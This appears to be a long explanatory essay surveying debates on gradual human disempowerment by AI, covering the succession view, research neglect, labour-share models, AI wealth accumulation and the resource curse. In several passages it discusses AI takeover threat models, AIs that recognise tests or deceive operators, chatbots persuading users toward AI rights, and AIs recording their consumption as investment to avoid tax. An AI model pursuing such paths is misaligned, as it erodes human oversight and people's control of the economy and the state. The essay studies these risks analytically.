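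People can become obsolete at a few activities or at nearly all of them, and they can also wrongly believe they are obsolete. Danaher doubts that humans in general could become obsolete at everything. People keep finding new things to do, and they value some activities for their own sake. Machines have long been better than humans at chess, but people still train for tournaments and enjoy them. Likewise, people don't value friendship and family life mainly for what these produce.

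He therefore thinks people should build a culture that doesn't judge the value of a life by its usefulness. This is a good answer to the fear that life without work would be pointless, since people can enjoy chess even though computers play it better. But people also need to be able to afford food, and his answer doesn't address Duvenaud's worry that those in power will treat people worse once they no longer need them.

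### The succession view

The succession view is that it would be acceptable or good for AIs to inherit the future from humans. Barnett wants humans to live alongside AIs and keep their rights, but someone can hold the succession view without insisting on either.

The economist Robin Hanson predicted in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016) that robots would eventually do almost every task better than humans, though it might take centuries, and that they or their owners would then receive almost all the money paid for work. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he argues that people should think of AIs as their descendants. He compares AIs with the people who may one day live in space, except that AIs will spread through the range of possible minds instead of through physical space. Once some people live in space, those on Earth might have reason to take their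 own side, but he says that before then evolution gives nobody a general reason to be hostile to one kind of descendant. He calls fighting AIs for their strangeness "a huge evolutionary mistake" because natural selection favours instincts to help one's descendants, however strange they are.

*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about memetics, the study of how ideas spread, quotes this passage and rejects it as a basic confusion. AIs inherit people's ideas but not their genes. If a gene led people to favour AIs over their own children, natural selection would tend to eliminate it. In any case, evolution is a poor guide to what is good, since it has rewarded conquerors who killed their rivals and fathered many children.

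Hanson's better argument is that human values will change too. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Frank Lantz recounts that a critic called Katja worried that AIs might only want to make a profit. Hanson replied that people already want that. She thought they mostly want it as a means to other things, such as being liked. Hanson is right that nobody can keep human values fixed. But if human values might also change for the worse, that is a reason to worry about changes in human values as well as about AIs.

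Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who helped found reinforcement learning (training a system through trial and reward), also relies on the idea that AI's rise is inevitable. In *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, he suggests seeing AI as the universe's "inevitable next big step" and says that, if so, people should embrace it with courage, pride and a sense of adventure. He opposes centralised control based on fear and prefers decentralised cooperation. In another talk, reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that treating powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical and suggested that they might eventually become our successors.

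His concern about slavery resembles Barnett's and deserves the same consideration. The claim about inevitability doesn't help his case, because people can still care about when and how an inevitable event happens, as they do with death.

A commenter on *Alignment and Succession* agreed that maximising a single quantity, such as some formal measure of intelligence, would be a mistake, but pointed out that successionists don't have to want that. Someone who wanted to replace every human with a copy of the AI model Claude 3 Opus would also be a successionist. This version of the view avoids the bizarre goal of maximising one quantity, but all the humans would still be gone, which is what most people object to.

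### Why the succession view might spread

Jan Kulveit thinks ideas like these may spread whether or not they are true, because they are comforting. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), he argues that most people who build advanced AI are conflicted, because they know the basic arguments that it could be catastrophic but want to think of themselves as good. Other people feel sad that machines may surpass them, dread extinction, or don't want to end up on the losing side of history. Believing that AIs are humanity's worthy and inevitable heirs can make all of these people feel better, and it lets the builders see themselves as heroes.

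Kulveit expects people to build this ideology from ideas they already have, such as guilt about humanity's treatment of animals, opposition to racism, and faith in progress. He quotes *The future of AI is already written*, an essay by Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, as an example of the appeal to inevitability. He thinks chatbots may spread such ideas too, because a chatbot that claims to be conscious can win sympathy and attract more users.

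Richard Ngo, another writer on AI, thought it was bad form to speculate about opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. He said someone could write a very similar post about the AI safety movement. Kulveit replied that he had some similar concerns about people who predict doom, and accepted that he could have used several examples. Another commenter thought many people reach the succession view by reasoning about consciousness and ethics. Kulveit doubted this, because clever people can find profound-sounding arguments for almost any ethical position, and he thought hardly any philosophers endorsed the versions of the view he had described.

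If Kulveit is right about why the succession view spreads, its popularity is weak evidence that it is true. Suppose that 60% of AI developers would accept the view whether or not it was correct, because it comforts them. Finding out that 60% of them accept it would then be no evidence for or against it, and we would still have to examine their reasons. The same applies to people who fear AI, some of whom may enjoy feeling that they are saving the world.

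Barnett has faced this charge personally. He helped start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and a critic accused him and his co-authors of inventing clever reasons to see themselves as heroes. Someone else replied that they had held similar views well before they started the company, and Barnett's forum posts from 2024 support this in his case. Even if the critic were right about Barnett's motives, that would not answer Barnett's question about why it should matter what a mind is made of.

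In his appendix, Kulveit accepts that some form of succession might one day be desirable, but says this doesn't show that the form we would get by default is good. Humans could first become much wiser, individually and together, and then decide. He also warns against mistaking persuasive AIs for morally wise ones, since some versions of ChatGPT have already persuaded users to campaign for AI rights.

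Barnett could accept part of this, because he too wants people to extend freedoms to AIs cautiously. But he also wants to speed up AI development, since he expects it to produce medical breakthroughs that could save billions of lives. Faster development would leave people less time to become wiser before they have to choose.

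## Whether the risk gets too little attention

People could use the time before AI changes their institutions to work on other dangers instead. Someone who calls gradual disempowerment underrated may mean that people underestimate how likely it is, that too few people work on it, or that one more researcher would achieve more by working on it than on another problem, such as AI takeover.

None of these claims implies the others. People may underestimate a danger that no researcher knows how to reduce. A university might want ten times as many people studying gradual disempowerment, but hire someone to study AI takeover because that field has an even greater shortage of researchers. A funder who accepts the usual estimates of the risk, and thinks the field is big enough, might still pay for one more project because it is cheap and nobody has tried it.

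In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud said that research on AIs seizing control still gets far too little investment. He thinks gradual disempowerment gets even less relative to its importance, but is also much harder to make progress on. His view is a reason to want more people in both fields, but it doesn't settle which field an additional person should join.

A member of Forethought, a small research group that studies the transition to very capable AI, doubted the value of working on gradual disempowerment. They argued that people would probably see the bad versions coming and stop them, that the likelier versions seemed "alien" rather than bad, and that history is hard to steer. A critic replied that many people were not seeing it coming, and that foresight does not help much when everyone gains by carrying on. The critic agreed that nobody yet knew how to solve the problem, but saw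 this as a reason to start, since a solution might take a lot of work.

### Shell games and flinches

Kulveit thinks many people who could follow the argument avoid it instead. By early 2025, he had been having conversations about the risk for a year and a half.

Kulveit uses the term "shell game" for the habit of answering a worry about the economy, the state or culture by pointing to one of the other two. If he says automation will take away people's economic power, someone answers that the state will share out the money. If he says a state may stop listening to citizens it doesn't need, someone answers that democratic culture will prevent that. If he says AI may change the culture, someone suggests an economic or political remedy. He finds each answer reasonable by itself, but objects that the institution expected to help is losing its need for people too. He heard such answers most often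 from specialists in one of the three areas.

He calls another habit a "flinch", in which a researcher agrees that AI could make workers less important, then wants to discuss whether machines will ever be better than people at giving massages. Others say that this is just Christiano's old story, or that aligned AI will solve the problem if anything can.

Kulveit also blames incentives. The leading AI companies made their plans when their founders were worried about technical dangers and about who would control AI, so a researcher there gains little by asking what happens if everything works as intended. His example is an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which is detailed about curing diseases and vague about what people will do once the economy doesn't need them. Researchers elsewhere have built careers around other accounts of AI risk, and a project that covers economics,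 politics and culture is hard to get funded. He guessed that fewer than ten economists were taking the problem seriously. He offered all this as a personal impression, and said at the end that he didn't really know what was going on.

### What inattention can show

One reader's simpler explanation was that most people hear a short summary, think Kulveit is wrong, and don't trust him enough to study the details. This reader stopped after the paper's executive summary because the scenario conflicted with their expectations that power would be more concentrated, that AI would improve faster, and that aligning AI to any goal would be hard. They held these views only loosely, but still thought another hour with the paper would be a poor use of time.

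Other readers also thought Kulveit was reading too much into it. One had spent 20 to 30 minutes on the paper and had not found it easy, and predicted that a recommendation from someone prestigious would win over more people than a 50% improvement in the arguments. Another pointed out that even people who agree with a new idea rarely have time to work on it. A third said many researchers deliberately favor problems that are more obviously real and have clearer next steps. That reader wanted Kulveit to work through what a particular state might look like in five years.

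People would put the paper down if it described a real danger that made them uncomfortable or if its argument were weak, so the fact that they do is little evidence about how likely gradual disempowerment is. To show that people flinch from this idea in particular, Kulveit would have to compare it with others, for instance by giving the same readers an equally long paper about an equally unfamiliar risk and seeing whether they read more of it.

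The charge of playing a shell game is more useful, because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. If an economist says the state will look after people, we can ask her why it would still do so when it no longer needs them. If she answers that voters will insist, she must then explain why politicians would still have to listen to voters. But if she says a constitution adopted now would be very hard to repeal later, she has given a reason, and Kulveit would have to show that it is wrong. Institutions do sometimes rescue one another, so mentioning a second institution isn't a fallacy in itself.

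### How much attention it gets

The claim that too few people work on the problem depends mostly on the impressions of people already working on it. The 80,000 Hours problem profile lists four organisations where someone might do relevant research, but gives no headcount or budget. They are Forethought, Rethink Priorities, the funder Coefficient Giving, and the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, which led the original paper. When it launched in 2025, Forethought had enough money to last until about March 2026, all of it from two donors, and was looking for another $1–2 million. It also studies coups, the ownership of space and the rights of AIs, so even its full budget wouldn't show how much it spends on gradual disempowerment.

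The idea has spread. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Kulveit and colleagues and includes gradual, systemic change among the ways people could lose control of AI. *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, uses real conversations with chatbots to study how individuals become disempowered. It counts someone as disempowered if deferring to an AI leads her to, say, a distorted view of reality or value judgements that aren't really her own, but not merely for deferring. The study also explains how such effects could add up. Suppose that newspapers staffed by people and AIs are cheaper to run than those staffed by people alone, but express values that the journalists would not have chosen. If the cheaper papers drive out the others, those values will spread even though no reader or journalist preferred them.

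*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, has a category for the loss of human agency and autonomy. One participant suspected that people would lose track of millions of interacting AI agents. Another mentioned gradual disempowerment as a danger that cheap, practical controls seldom address. But the category also covers individuals who feel powerless or let their thinking weaken, so experts could rank it highly without worrying that humanity as a whole will lose influence.

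The section on human autonomy in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is also mostly about individuals, such as people who think less critically, trust automated advice too much or become emotionally dependent on chatbots. It then raises the possibility of such effects accumulating across the economy, politics and society until they cross some threshold. It calls this "highly speculative" and adds that researchers lack methods to detect or measure it. Researchers can hardly produce the missing evidence until somebody develops those methods, although a sceptic could take the lack of evidence and methods as a reason to work on something better understood.

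AI companies pay attention to a different kind of loss of control. Chin and colleagues report that several of them cover it in their safety policies, and give Meta's 2026 policy as an example. That policy covers whether people can understand and oversee AI systems, and its warning signs include the ability to do AI research independently and to recognise a test. These are sensible things to look for in an AI that might escape or deceive its operators. But the AI in the 80,000 Hours example, whose strategy was so good that the board couldn't risk overruling it, might show no sign of trying to evade anyone.

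### Whether more people would help

80,000 Hours wants more people to clarify the problem and perhaps find ways to address it. It thinks historians, philosophers, economists and political scientists could contribute, along with computer scientists. It expects government and policy jobs to become important at some point, if researchers better understand the threat and possible solutions.

Duvenaud wants the same kinds of experts to study the risk. He calls himself an amateur in their subjects and hopes his analysis is naive enough to provoke them into doing a better one. He complains that most economists assume machines will always make human workers more useful, and never model what happens if that assumption fails. Wiblin adds that even an economist who expects the assumption to hold for the next decade should want some colleagues to consider a 5% chance that it won't.

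Many people already want better governments and better forecasts, so Duvenaud admits that in one sense the work isn't neglected. But he thinks few of them are asking how language models could help, or planning for a future in which people could lose almost everything because of bad institutions. One of his own projects would test whether AI can forecast social change. He is working with Alec Radford, who helped create OpenAI's GPT models, and several others to train a model only on text from before about 1930. They can then check what probability it assigns to real headlines from 1940, improve their method until the forecasts are good, and use the same method on a present-day model to forecast 2035. Better forecasts could help even if gradual disempowerment is unlikely, but a method that works for the 1940s may fail in an economy that no longer needs people.

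The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of Forethought, has made a broader appeal for about 15% of the effective altruism movement's members, rising to 30% or more, to work mainly on problems outside its traditional ones. The problems he lists include gradual disempowerment, AI persuasion, the welfare of AIs and coups that use AI. He thinks the problems AGI will bring other than technical alignment and biological risks are together at least as important as those two. Too few people are also going into this work, partly because some employers pay new technical safety researchers around $1 million a year, including shares. He adds that if AI progresses quickly, a student who needs three years of training may be too late to help with alignment, but many of the social problems will still be there.

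This argument supports the whole list, so someone could accept it and choose to work on coups instead of gradual disempowerment. MacAskill recognises that it is less persuasive to people who think AI takeover is very likely. He also says that these fields can't yet absorb many newcomers because they have few organisations and training programmes, and he expects most people to take other jobs for now and switch later. He may therefore be right that the area is neglected even if an extra volunteer could not do much there today.

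MacAskill thinks the new fields especially need effective altruists, because they care about the scale of a problem and change their minds readily. Raymond Douglas, one of the original paper's authors, worries about such newcomers because, he says, they also tend to be consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and to think in terms of individuals. Someone who thinks this way might study how much each citizen gains when a ministry adopts AI, and miss that the ministry no longer answers to citizens. Douglas said that if he could double the number of people in these fields, but all the new ones leaned towards consequentialism, he didn't think he would want to.

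He is concerned about balance, and he still encourages people who want to recruit effective altruists to think about their blind spots. A field this small could also inherit its founders' blind spots, so keeping newcomers out wouldn't protect it. But he gives a good reason not to measure progress by headcount, since fifty researchers who share one outlook might notice less than ten with different outlooks.

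### Whether the work can wait

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that work on the problem can wait even if the risk isn't negligible. Preventing an AI or a group of plotters from seizing power is urgent because people may not find out until it is too late, and the AI or the plotters will resist any attempt to stop them. Gradual disempowerment would give people time to watch what was happening. Suppose that in 2035 a government finds that its citizens can no longer understand the laws its AI drafts. It would know which laws were causing trouble and could ask a much better AI for help, whereas a researcher today has to guess. Davidson adds that people would have a very strong incentive to act if they were all about to lose everything.

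When there are only a few good researchers to assign, this is a strong reason to put most of them on takeovers and coups first. But it holds only if people in 2035 can notice the problem and still have the power to do something about it.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control could shrink so subtly that nobody notices until people have already given up their authority. For example, the formal procedure might stay the same, with an officer signing every order an AI proposes, long after she has stopped having time to question any of them.

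People may also lose the skills they would need to take work back from AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which clinicians who had used AI for three months became 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Neither result is alarming by itself, and the clinicians might recover with practice. But a ministry that stopped drafting laws for ten years might have nobody left who had ever drafted one.

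*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) goes further and treats inattention as a cause of the problem. It argues that once AI systems allocate resources, institutions will cut human deliberation because it will look like an expensive delay. A government that ignored slow dangers might then be unable to correct its priorities, contrary to the usual assumption, because by 2035 it might have closed the department that should have raised the alarm. This is a conjecture about a future that the paper sets around 2049, so it isn't evidence of how quickly the ability to respond would decay.

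The word "gradual" may make waiting sound safer than it is. A reader of Kulveit's complaint thought most people would take "gradual" to mean decades, although at the present rate of AI progress the process might last only months or a few years. Davidson assumes it would take years. A shorter process would leave people less time to learn from experience before they had to act.

The disagreement is about whether people will learn how to respond to gradual disempowerment faster than they lose the ability to respond. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI policy in general, in which acting early could produce useless or harmful rules and waiting could leave society exposed. Nobody has measured how fast people are learning to respond to gradual disempowerment or how fast they are losing the ability, so governments would find it hard to tell when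 they had waited too long.

That makes Davidson's argument weaker against some kinds of work than others. A government can probably put off designing the tax system for an economy run by AI until it knows more about that economy. But if it wants to know in 2035 how much influence people have lost, it will need records of how much they had before. One of Duvenaud's co-authors, who runs the forecasting site Metaculus, is helping to develop a Gradual Disempowerment Index for this sort of purpose. Duvenaud says it is hard even to define what such an index should measure, because a researcher has to decide what it means for a group to want something and what would have happened if the group had wanted something else.

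## Who would hold wealth and state power once human work is not needed

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson thinks the case for gradual disempowerment has a gap when it comes to wealth. He accepts that people will stop earning wages, but says the income from the machines will go to their owners, who are people. A woman who loses her job to a robot but holds shares in the company that makes it has replaced her wages with income from those shares. Humans as a group could go on receiving all the world's income, although a small number of them might get most of it.

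Davidson, like Finnveden, thinks that if AIs earned wages, competition might push their pay down to the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. If they earned more, he thinks governments could easily tax the income at over 50% and give the money to people.

### Where the income would go

Most economic models support the first step of his argument. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explain why workers have kept such a large share of income until now. A carpenter gets little from a third hammer. As people accumulate equipment, each extra piece earns less, and the time of the workers who use it becomes more valuable. Capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between 20 and 40%. But if robots could swing the hammers, owners could keep adding robots without needing more carpenters, and capital's share would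 rise towards 100%.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar result with a formal model. He assumes that AI can do every kind of work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. The amount of any one kind of work that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is human labour, Q is the computing power assigned to the work, and α is how much computing power it takes to replace one unit of labour. Some work, such as producing energy, is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy can't keep growing unless more of it gets done. The supply of people is fixed, so computers must eventually do the bottleneck work, with or without human help. Other work, perhaps in hotels or the arts, may stay human because replacing the people isn't worth the computing power.

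In this model, wages stay above zero. Suppose the chips needed to replace a bookkeeper could earn $40,000 a year doing something else. Employing her frees those chips, so she is worth up to $40,000 to an employer. If the economy then grows a thousandfold, she still earns at most $40,000. Restrepo expects average pay to be higher than before AGI, even as labour's share of income falls to zero. For scale, he cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that the world's computers might eventually perform 10^54. Eight billion brains would perform less than 10^28.

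Davidson therefore doesn't need to assume that wages vanish. Kulveit and colleagues don't need to either, because their argument is about people's share of influence. But the model has only one kind of output, so it can't show whether $40,000 would still buy enough food if land became scarce.

According to Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, labour's share falls towards zero in every standard model in which automation goes far enough. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows what changes if it stops slightly short. Suppose that output depends on mental work and physical work according to the formula

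Y = A × (mental work)^(1−β) × (physical work)^β

and that machines never learn to do one essential physical task. As computers make mental work abundant, the price of the remaining human work rises just enough to keep labour's share at β. If β is 0.2, workers receive a fifth of all income however many computers there are.

That would leave people with real bargaining power. It depends on whether such a task exists and how easily the economy can do without it. Economists could look for signs of this by checking whether labour's share of income levels off as robots improve. Wages alone would be weaker evidence, because pay can rise while labour's share falls. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling labour share accounted for 16% of real wage growth in the United States between 1954 and 2019.

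### Who could own the machines

Even if all the income goes to human owners, many people would receive little of it because they own almost nothing. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and in 2022, 42% had no shares. Housing makes up about half of the wealth of the poorer 50%, and a cheap house in Kansas City can't be used to build robots. Economists measure income inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it. For American incomes before redistribution, it is 0.42. Trammell and Patel think it might settle at around 0.95 after full automation, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

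People with savings may not be able to buy the right assets either. When Davidson suggested that AIs could invest on people's behalf, a defender of the original paper replied that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Trammell and Patel report that private companies' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% by the time they wrote. They expect the share to keep rising because outsiders find it hard to value a company whose main asset is secret technology. If a few people held nearly all the wealth, a company would also have little reason to sell shares to everyone else.

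Index funds, which buy a small piece of every large listed company, might not solve the problem. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* points out that they mostly hold established firms. Their investors could therefore miss gains that go to new firms, just as someone who had bought a share of every large English estate in 1780 would have missed the gains from the cotton mills.

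But another commenter pointed out to Davidson's critic that these barriers keep out AIs at least as much as people. A rich investor with good contacts and an AI adviser could buy into a private company that would be closed to both a schoolteacher and an independent AI. The exclusion of small investors is therefore good evidence that a few people will become extremely rich, but only weak evidence that people as a whole will lose out to AIs.

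A similar reply applies to the example of the aristocrats, who lost their dominance to industrialists working for themselves. A commenter asked what would have happened if the aristocrats had owned some share of the capital and had the same share of industrialists and workers devoted entirely to making them richer. The aristocrats would probably have kept their share. Aligned AI could give today's owners of capital that kind of workforce, so the comparison is much less worrying if researchers solve alignment.

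### How a small share could become a large one

In the comments on the forum post by Kulveit and colleagues, Turner asked Barnett whether AIs would end up owning all the capital if they invested better than people did. Suppose that AIs start with 1% of the world's assets and people have the other 99%. The AIs' holdings grow by 10% a year and people's by 7%, after people have paid for what they consume. The two are equal when

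99 × 1.07^t = 1 × 1.10^t

which gives t = ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.07), or about 166 years. If the economy grows faster, so that the rates are 30% and 20%, it takes about 57 years.

| AIs' growth per year | People's growth per year | Years until the holdings are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 166 |
| 30% | 20% | 57 |
| 10% | 9% | 503 |
| 10% | 10% | Never |
| 5%, after a 50% tax | 7% | Never, and the AIs' share shrinks |

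Cutting the AIs' starting share from 1% to 0.01% would only double the time they took to catch up in the first case, to about 333 years. People would also be very rich by the time the AIs caught up. In the first case, with the 1% start, their holdings would have grown about 76,000-fold. They would be disempowered only relative to the AIs, unless the price of necessities had risen even faster than their holdings.

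If AIs can't legally own property, people own the original 1% too, and their share stays at 100% whatever the growth rates. The result therefore requires that AIs can own assets and that their holdings keep growing faster than people's after tax.

The second condition is hard to meet. AIs could gain a larger share of wealth without being better investors if both groups earned 10% a year, people spent 3% of their assets each year, and AIs reinvested everything. But after fifty years people would be almost thirty times richer, and could easily spend a smaller fraction. If AIs gained by investing better, people could hire equally good AIs to invest for them. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument in which everyone has equally good AI advisers and therefore earns the same return, so nobody's share of wealth ever changes. For AIs to keep gaining,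 something has to stop people from using AI as well as AIs do. Misalignment would do that, which is why Davidson thinks this part of the threat depends on it.

A 30% tax on the AIs' returns would also close the gap, by cutting their growth from 10% to 7% and freezing their share. But the tax might be hard to collect. A critic of Davidson's suggested that AIs would have many ways to blur the line between business costs and their own consumption. An AI that wanted more chips for its own purposes could record them as an investment, much as a company owner might record a family holiday as a business trip. Davidson found this an interesting way for AIs to redirect an economy without paying tax, and noted that it could happen even if they earned no wages.

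### Whether AIs will own anything

Davidson sees no reason why competition would force people to give AIs property. He could tell his own AI to make as much money as possible, never check on it, and still legally own the proceeds.

One commenter doubted that competition would leave AIs with nothing to save, because the same reasoning would imply that companies can never grow. Some companies earn more than their costs, for example because they are large or have a network of users that nobody else can match, and some AIs might too. Davidson agreed that AIs' wages probably wouldn't fall to subsistence but thought they might come close. The worked example suggests that wages close to subsistence might not stop AIs from building up wealth, because an AI that saved a small surplus and reinvested it for long enough could become very rich unless somebody taxed it.

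In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz says he thinks Trammell and Patel assume the answer by leaving AIs out of the list of future owners. If the law lets AIs own capital, he expects them to end up with all of it. If it doesn't, he thinks AIs will find it very difficult to do business. An AI running a shipping line has to buy fuel and sign contracts, and its owner may not want to approve every purchase and contract. But managers already sign contracts for companies they don't own, so lawmakers could probably let AIs do the same without letting them own property.

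Governments can decide whether AIs may own property before AIs have much wealth. Davidson's argument would look weaker if countries began to recognise companies with no human owners, or if independent AIs started to accumulate savings. Kulveit and colleagues mention that some AI systems may effectively own themselves.

### Income in people's name

Kulveit's main reply to Davidson is that property rights last only because the state enforces them, though people in Britain or the United States tend to think of them as very stable. Davidson asked why this would matter more in future, since owners already rely on the state. Kulveit answered that full automation would put everyone in the position of a pensioner, who may go hungry if he loses his pension. Someone who can work can live on a salary and recover after their savings are stolen.

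The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compares relying on human property law in a world of superintelligent AI to waving an index card written in crayon at the sea. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks property law can restrain an AI that wants to take over, but it doesn't refute Davidson, who asks what would happen if AIs didn't want to. It is harder to dismiss the worry that AIs might respect only one another's property, because, as Mowshowitz points out, people have often taken the property of wealthy groups that had little power.

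Kulveit adds that people might collect income without controlling it. The predecessors of Britain's tax authority have collected customs since about the 13th century. Early kings had a lot of say over these taxes and could spend the revenue. The current king can't, although the authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs.

Davidson suggests a way to make people's income less dependent on the government in power. The state could tax AI once to give everyone some capital, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the interest. After that, each person would have an income without further redistribution. This would protect people from a government that wanted to cut benefits, but not from one that was willing to seize assets. They would still need enough political influence to deter seizure.

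### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel think that redistribution will get easier in one way. Governments now hesitate to tax income heavily because they want people to work hard and start businesses, and that reason disappears if machines do both. But investors can move capital abroad much more easily than workers can move themselves. If an investor has the same amount of capital in two countries and one raises its tax, he can leave his old factories where they are and build all his new ones in the other country. At a 5% return, the other country will have twice as much of his capital after around a decade. At a 100% return, this takes at most a year. Moving capital will also be easier if he no longer has to find skilled workers in the country he moves it to.

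They therefore think that only a high, progressive and global tax on capital could stop inequality from growing. Large countries can punish tax havens today because the havens' economies are small, but a haven that attracted most of the world's robots might soon have a larger economy than all other countries combined.

Mowshowitz is less worried about capital flight, because governments can restrict the movement of money and powerful countries can put pressure on weak ones. He also argues that keeping people alive would cost far less than limiting inequality. If world output grew a thousandfold, a 0.1% tax on it would raise as much as the whole world produces now. The harder question, in his view, is who would make the government collect it. He thinks that once most people have no economic or military power, the payments become charity, whether from the state or from private donors.

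Davidson's claim that governments could tax AI income is therefore more convincing economically than politically. A government could test part of this claim by taxing AI profits heavily while voters still have influence and seeing whether investors leave.

### A few people or nobody

Davidson concludes that these changes point towards power concentration. He guesses that everyone losing power after researchers have solved alignment is ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He does think the paper has found a new way for power to concentrate, in which the people at the top let competition continue and nobody has to plan a coup.

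He also questions the paper's claim that trouble in one institution will spread to the others. He points out that the economy, culture and the state all start out fairly healthy, so they might keep one another that way. Rich people could, for example, fund media they liked and lobby for laws that protected their wealth. Krueger replied that the feedback can easily go the other way, for instance if a culture comes to admire handing as much power as possible to AI. He added that even owners who wanted to cooperate might not be able to agree on how to divide the gains, because there is often no obviously fair way to do so.

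We could tell whether owners control the economy or nobody does by looking at what happens when an owner gives her AIs an order that costs money. Suppose a woman who owns a tenth of the world's robots tells them to spend 5% of her profits on restoring coral reefs. If they do it and she is still about as rich ten years later, she has power, however little everyone else has. If every owner who gives such orders soon loses her fortune to rivals, nobody is really choosing what the economy does, even though the robots always obey.

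Whether AIs or a few human owners end up with power matters even to people who would have no influence in either case, because measures against one outcome can make the other more likely. A law requiring every AI to obey its human owner would help prevent AIs from gaining power at humans' expense, but it would also give the owner of a million AIs a completely loyal army.

### The intelligence curse

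Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine describe this kind of power concentration in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series. The title refers to the resource curse, the idea that countries with a lot of oil or minerals often end up with worse governments. They compare every powerful institution to a rentier state, because companies and governments would get their income from AI and have no reason to invest in people.

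They expect companies to automate from the bottom up. A law firm might first stop hiring trainees, then need fewer associates, and finally replace most of its partners. This could hide the problem for a while, because the people in charge would be the last to lose their positions.

Drago and Laine recommend building AI that helps people do their work instead of replacing them, and making institutions more democratic. They also want technical defences against AI disasters, so that governments won't have to put AI under centralised control to prevent them. Trammell and Patel would rather redistribute capital directly than try to keep people necessary to production, which they think would require ever more extreme efforts and fail anyway. They compare redistribution to going to the gym, which people took up when physical work no longer kept them fit.

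But redistribution, unlike going to the gym, needs the consent of whoever controls the state. This supports Drago and Laine's case for keeping people useful for as long as possible. Even if people can't stay useful forever, the delay would give voters more time to secure a share of the capital.

### What oil has done to democracy

Political scientists have tested the resource curse in several ways, and their results conflict. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that depended more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he accounted for their income and whether they were in the Middle East. He found some support for three explanations. Governments with oil revenue could keep taxes low and spend generously, which reduced the demand for democracy. They could also afford more police and soldiers. Their citizens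 were less likely to move into the industrial and service jobs where people have often learned to organise.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that oil states may differ from other countries in ways unrelated to oil. Saudi Arabia and Denmark had very different governments long before either drilled for oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they compared countries with their own past, using data from as far back as 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources, and in many tests became more democratic. Venezuela was a dictatorship when its oil industry began and became a democracy in 1958, when it was one of the world's largest oil exporters.

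In *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011), Kevin Tsui looked at how much oil had been discovered in each country, because discoveries depend more on geology and less on government policy than oil sales do. He estimated that discovering 100 billion barrels, roughly what Iraq started with, leaves a country's level of democracy almost 20 percentage points below trend after three decades.

Jørgen Andersen and Ross then re-examined Haber and Menaldo's data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Many governments then nationalised the industry and kept the money. When Andersen and Ross allowed for this change, they found that oil did hinder transitions to democracy in the later period. In a 2015 review of the research, Ross concluded that oil tends to make authoritarian governments last longer.

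This supports a narrower claim than the one Drago and Laine need, because there is better evidence that the money helps dictators stay in office than that it turns democracies into dictatorships. The difference between the two periods also suggests that it matters who receives the money. AI profits go to private companies, at least at first, so a government would no longer depend on its taxpayers but would depend on those companies.

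More studies of oil states can't show what would happen without human workers, because every oil state still has them. Countries that start raising most of their revenue from AI companies might provide more useful evidence. If they cut spending on schools and restricted protests more than similar countries did, that would support the intelligence curse hypothesis. If they didn't, researchers would need to check whether those countries still needed people for something else.

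### How kings became figureheads

Davidson doubts that national leaders could lose their power to aligned AI. Kulveit replies that the British monarchy kept its formal authority after losing its real power, an example Duvenaud also uses. If presidents came to rubber-stamp whatever the government's AIs prepared, their successors might forget that they could refuse.

A commenter replied that kings lost much of their power by force. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed. Parliament's supporters later drove out James II and replaced him with a king who accepted much tighter limits. The American colonies broke away by force, and the French executed Louis XVI. After that, British monarchs peacefully gave up most of their remaining power, the commenter thinks because they knew what might happen if they refused. The equivalent with AI would be an AI takeover, in which AIs seize several countries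 by force and the rest surrender.

Another commenter thought the medieval king had never been as powerful as he looked. He depended on rich landowners, who accepted him because his court could settle their disputes and could remove him if he became too unpopular. When later kings tried to exercise the full power they had always claimed, he argued, they lost their reason for existing. The commenter who described the revolutions also suggested that writers such as Voltaire convinced some aristocrats to share power, though he considered this less important than the threat of violence.

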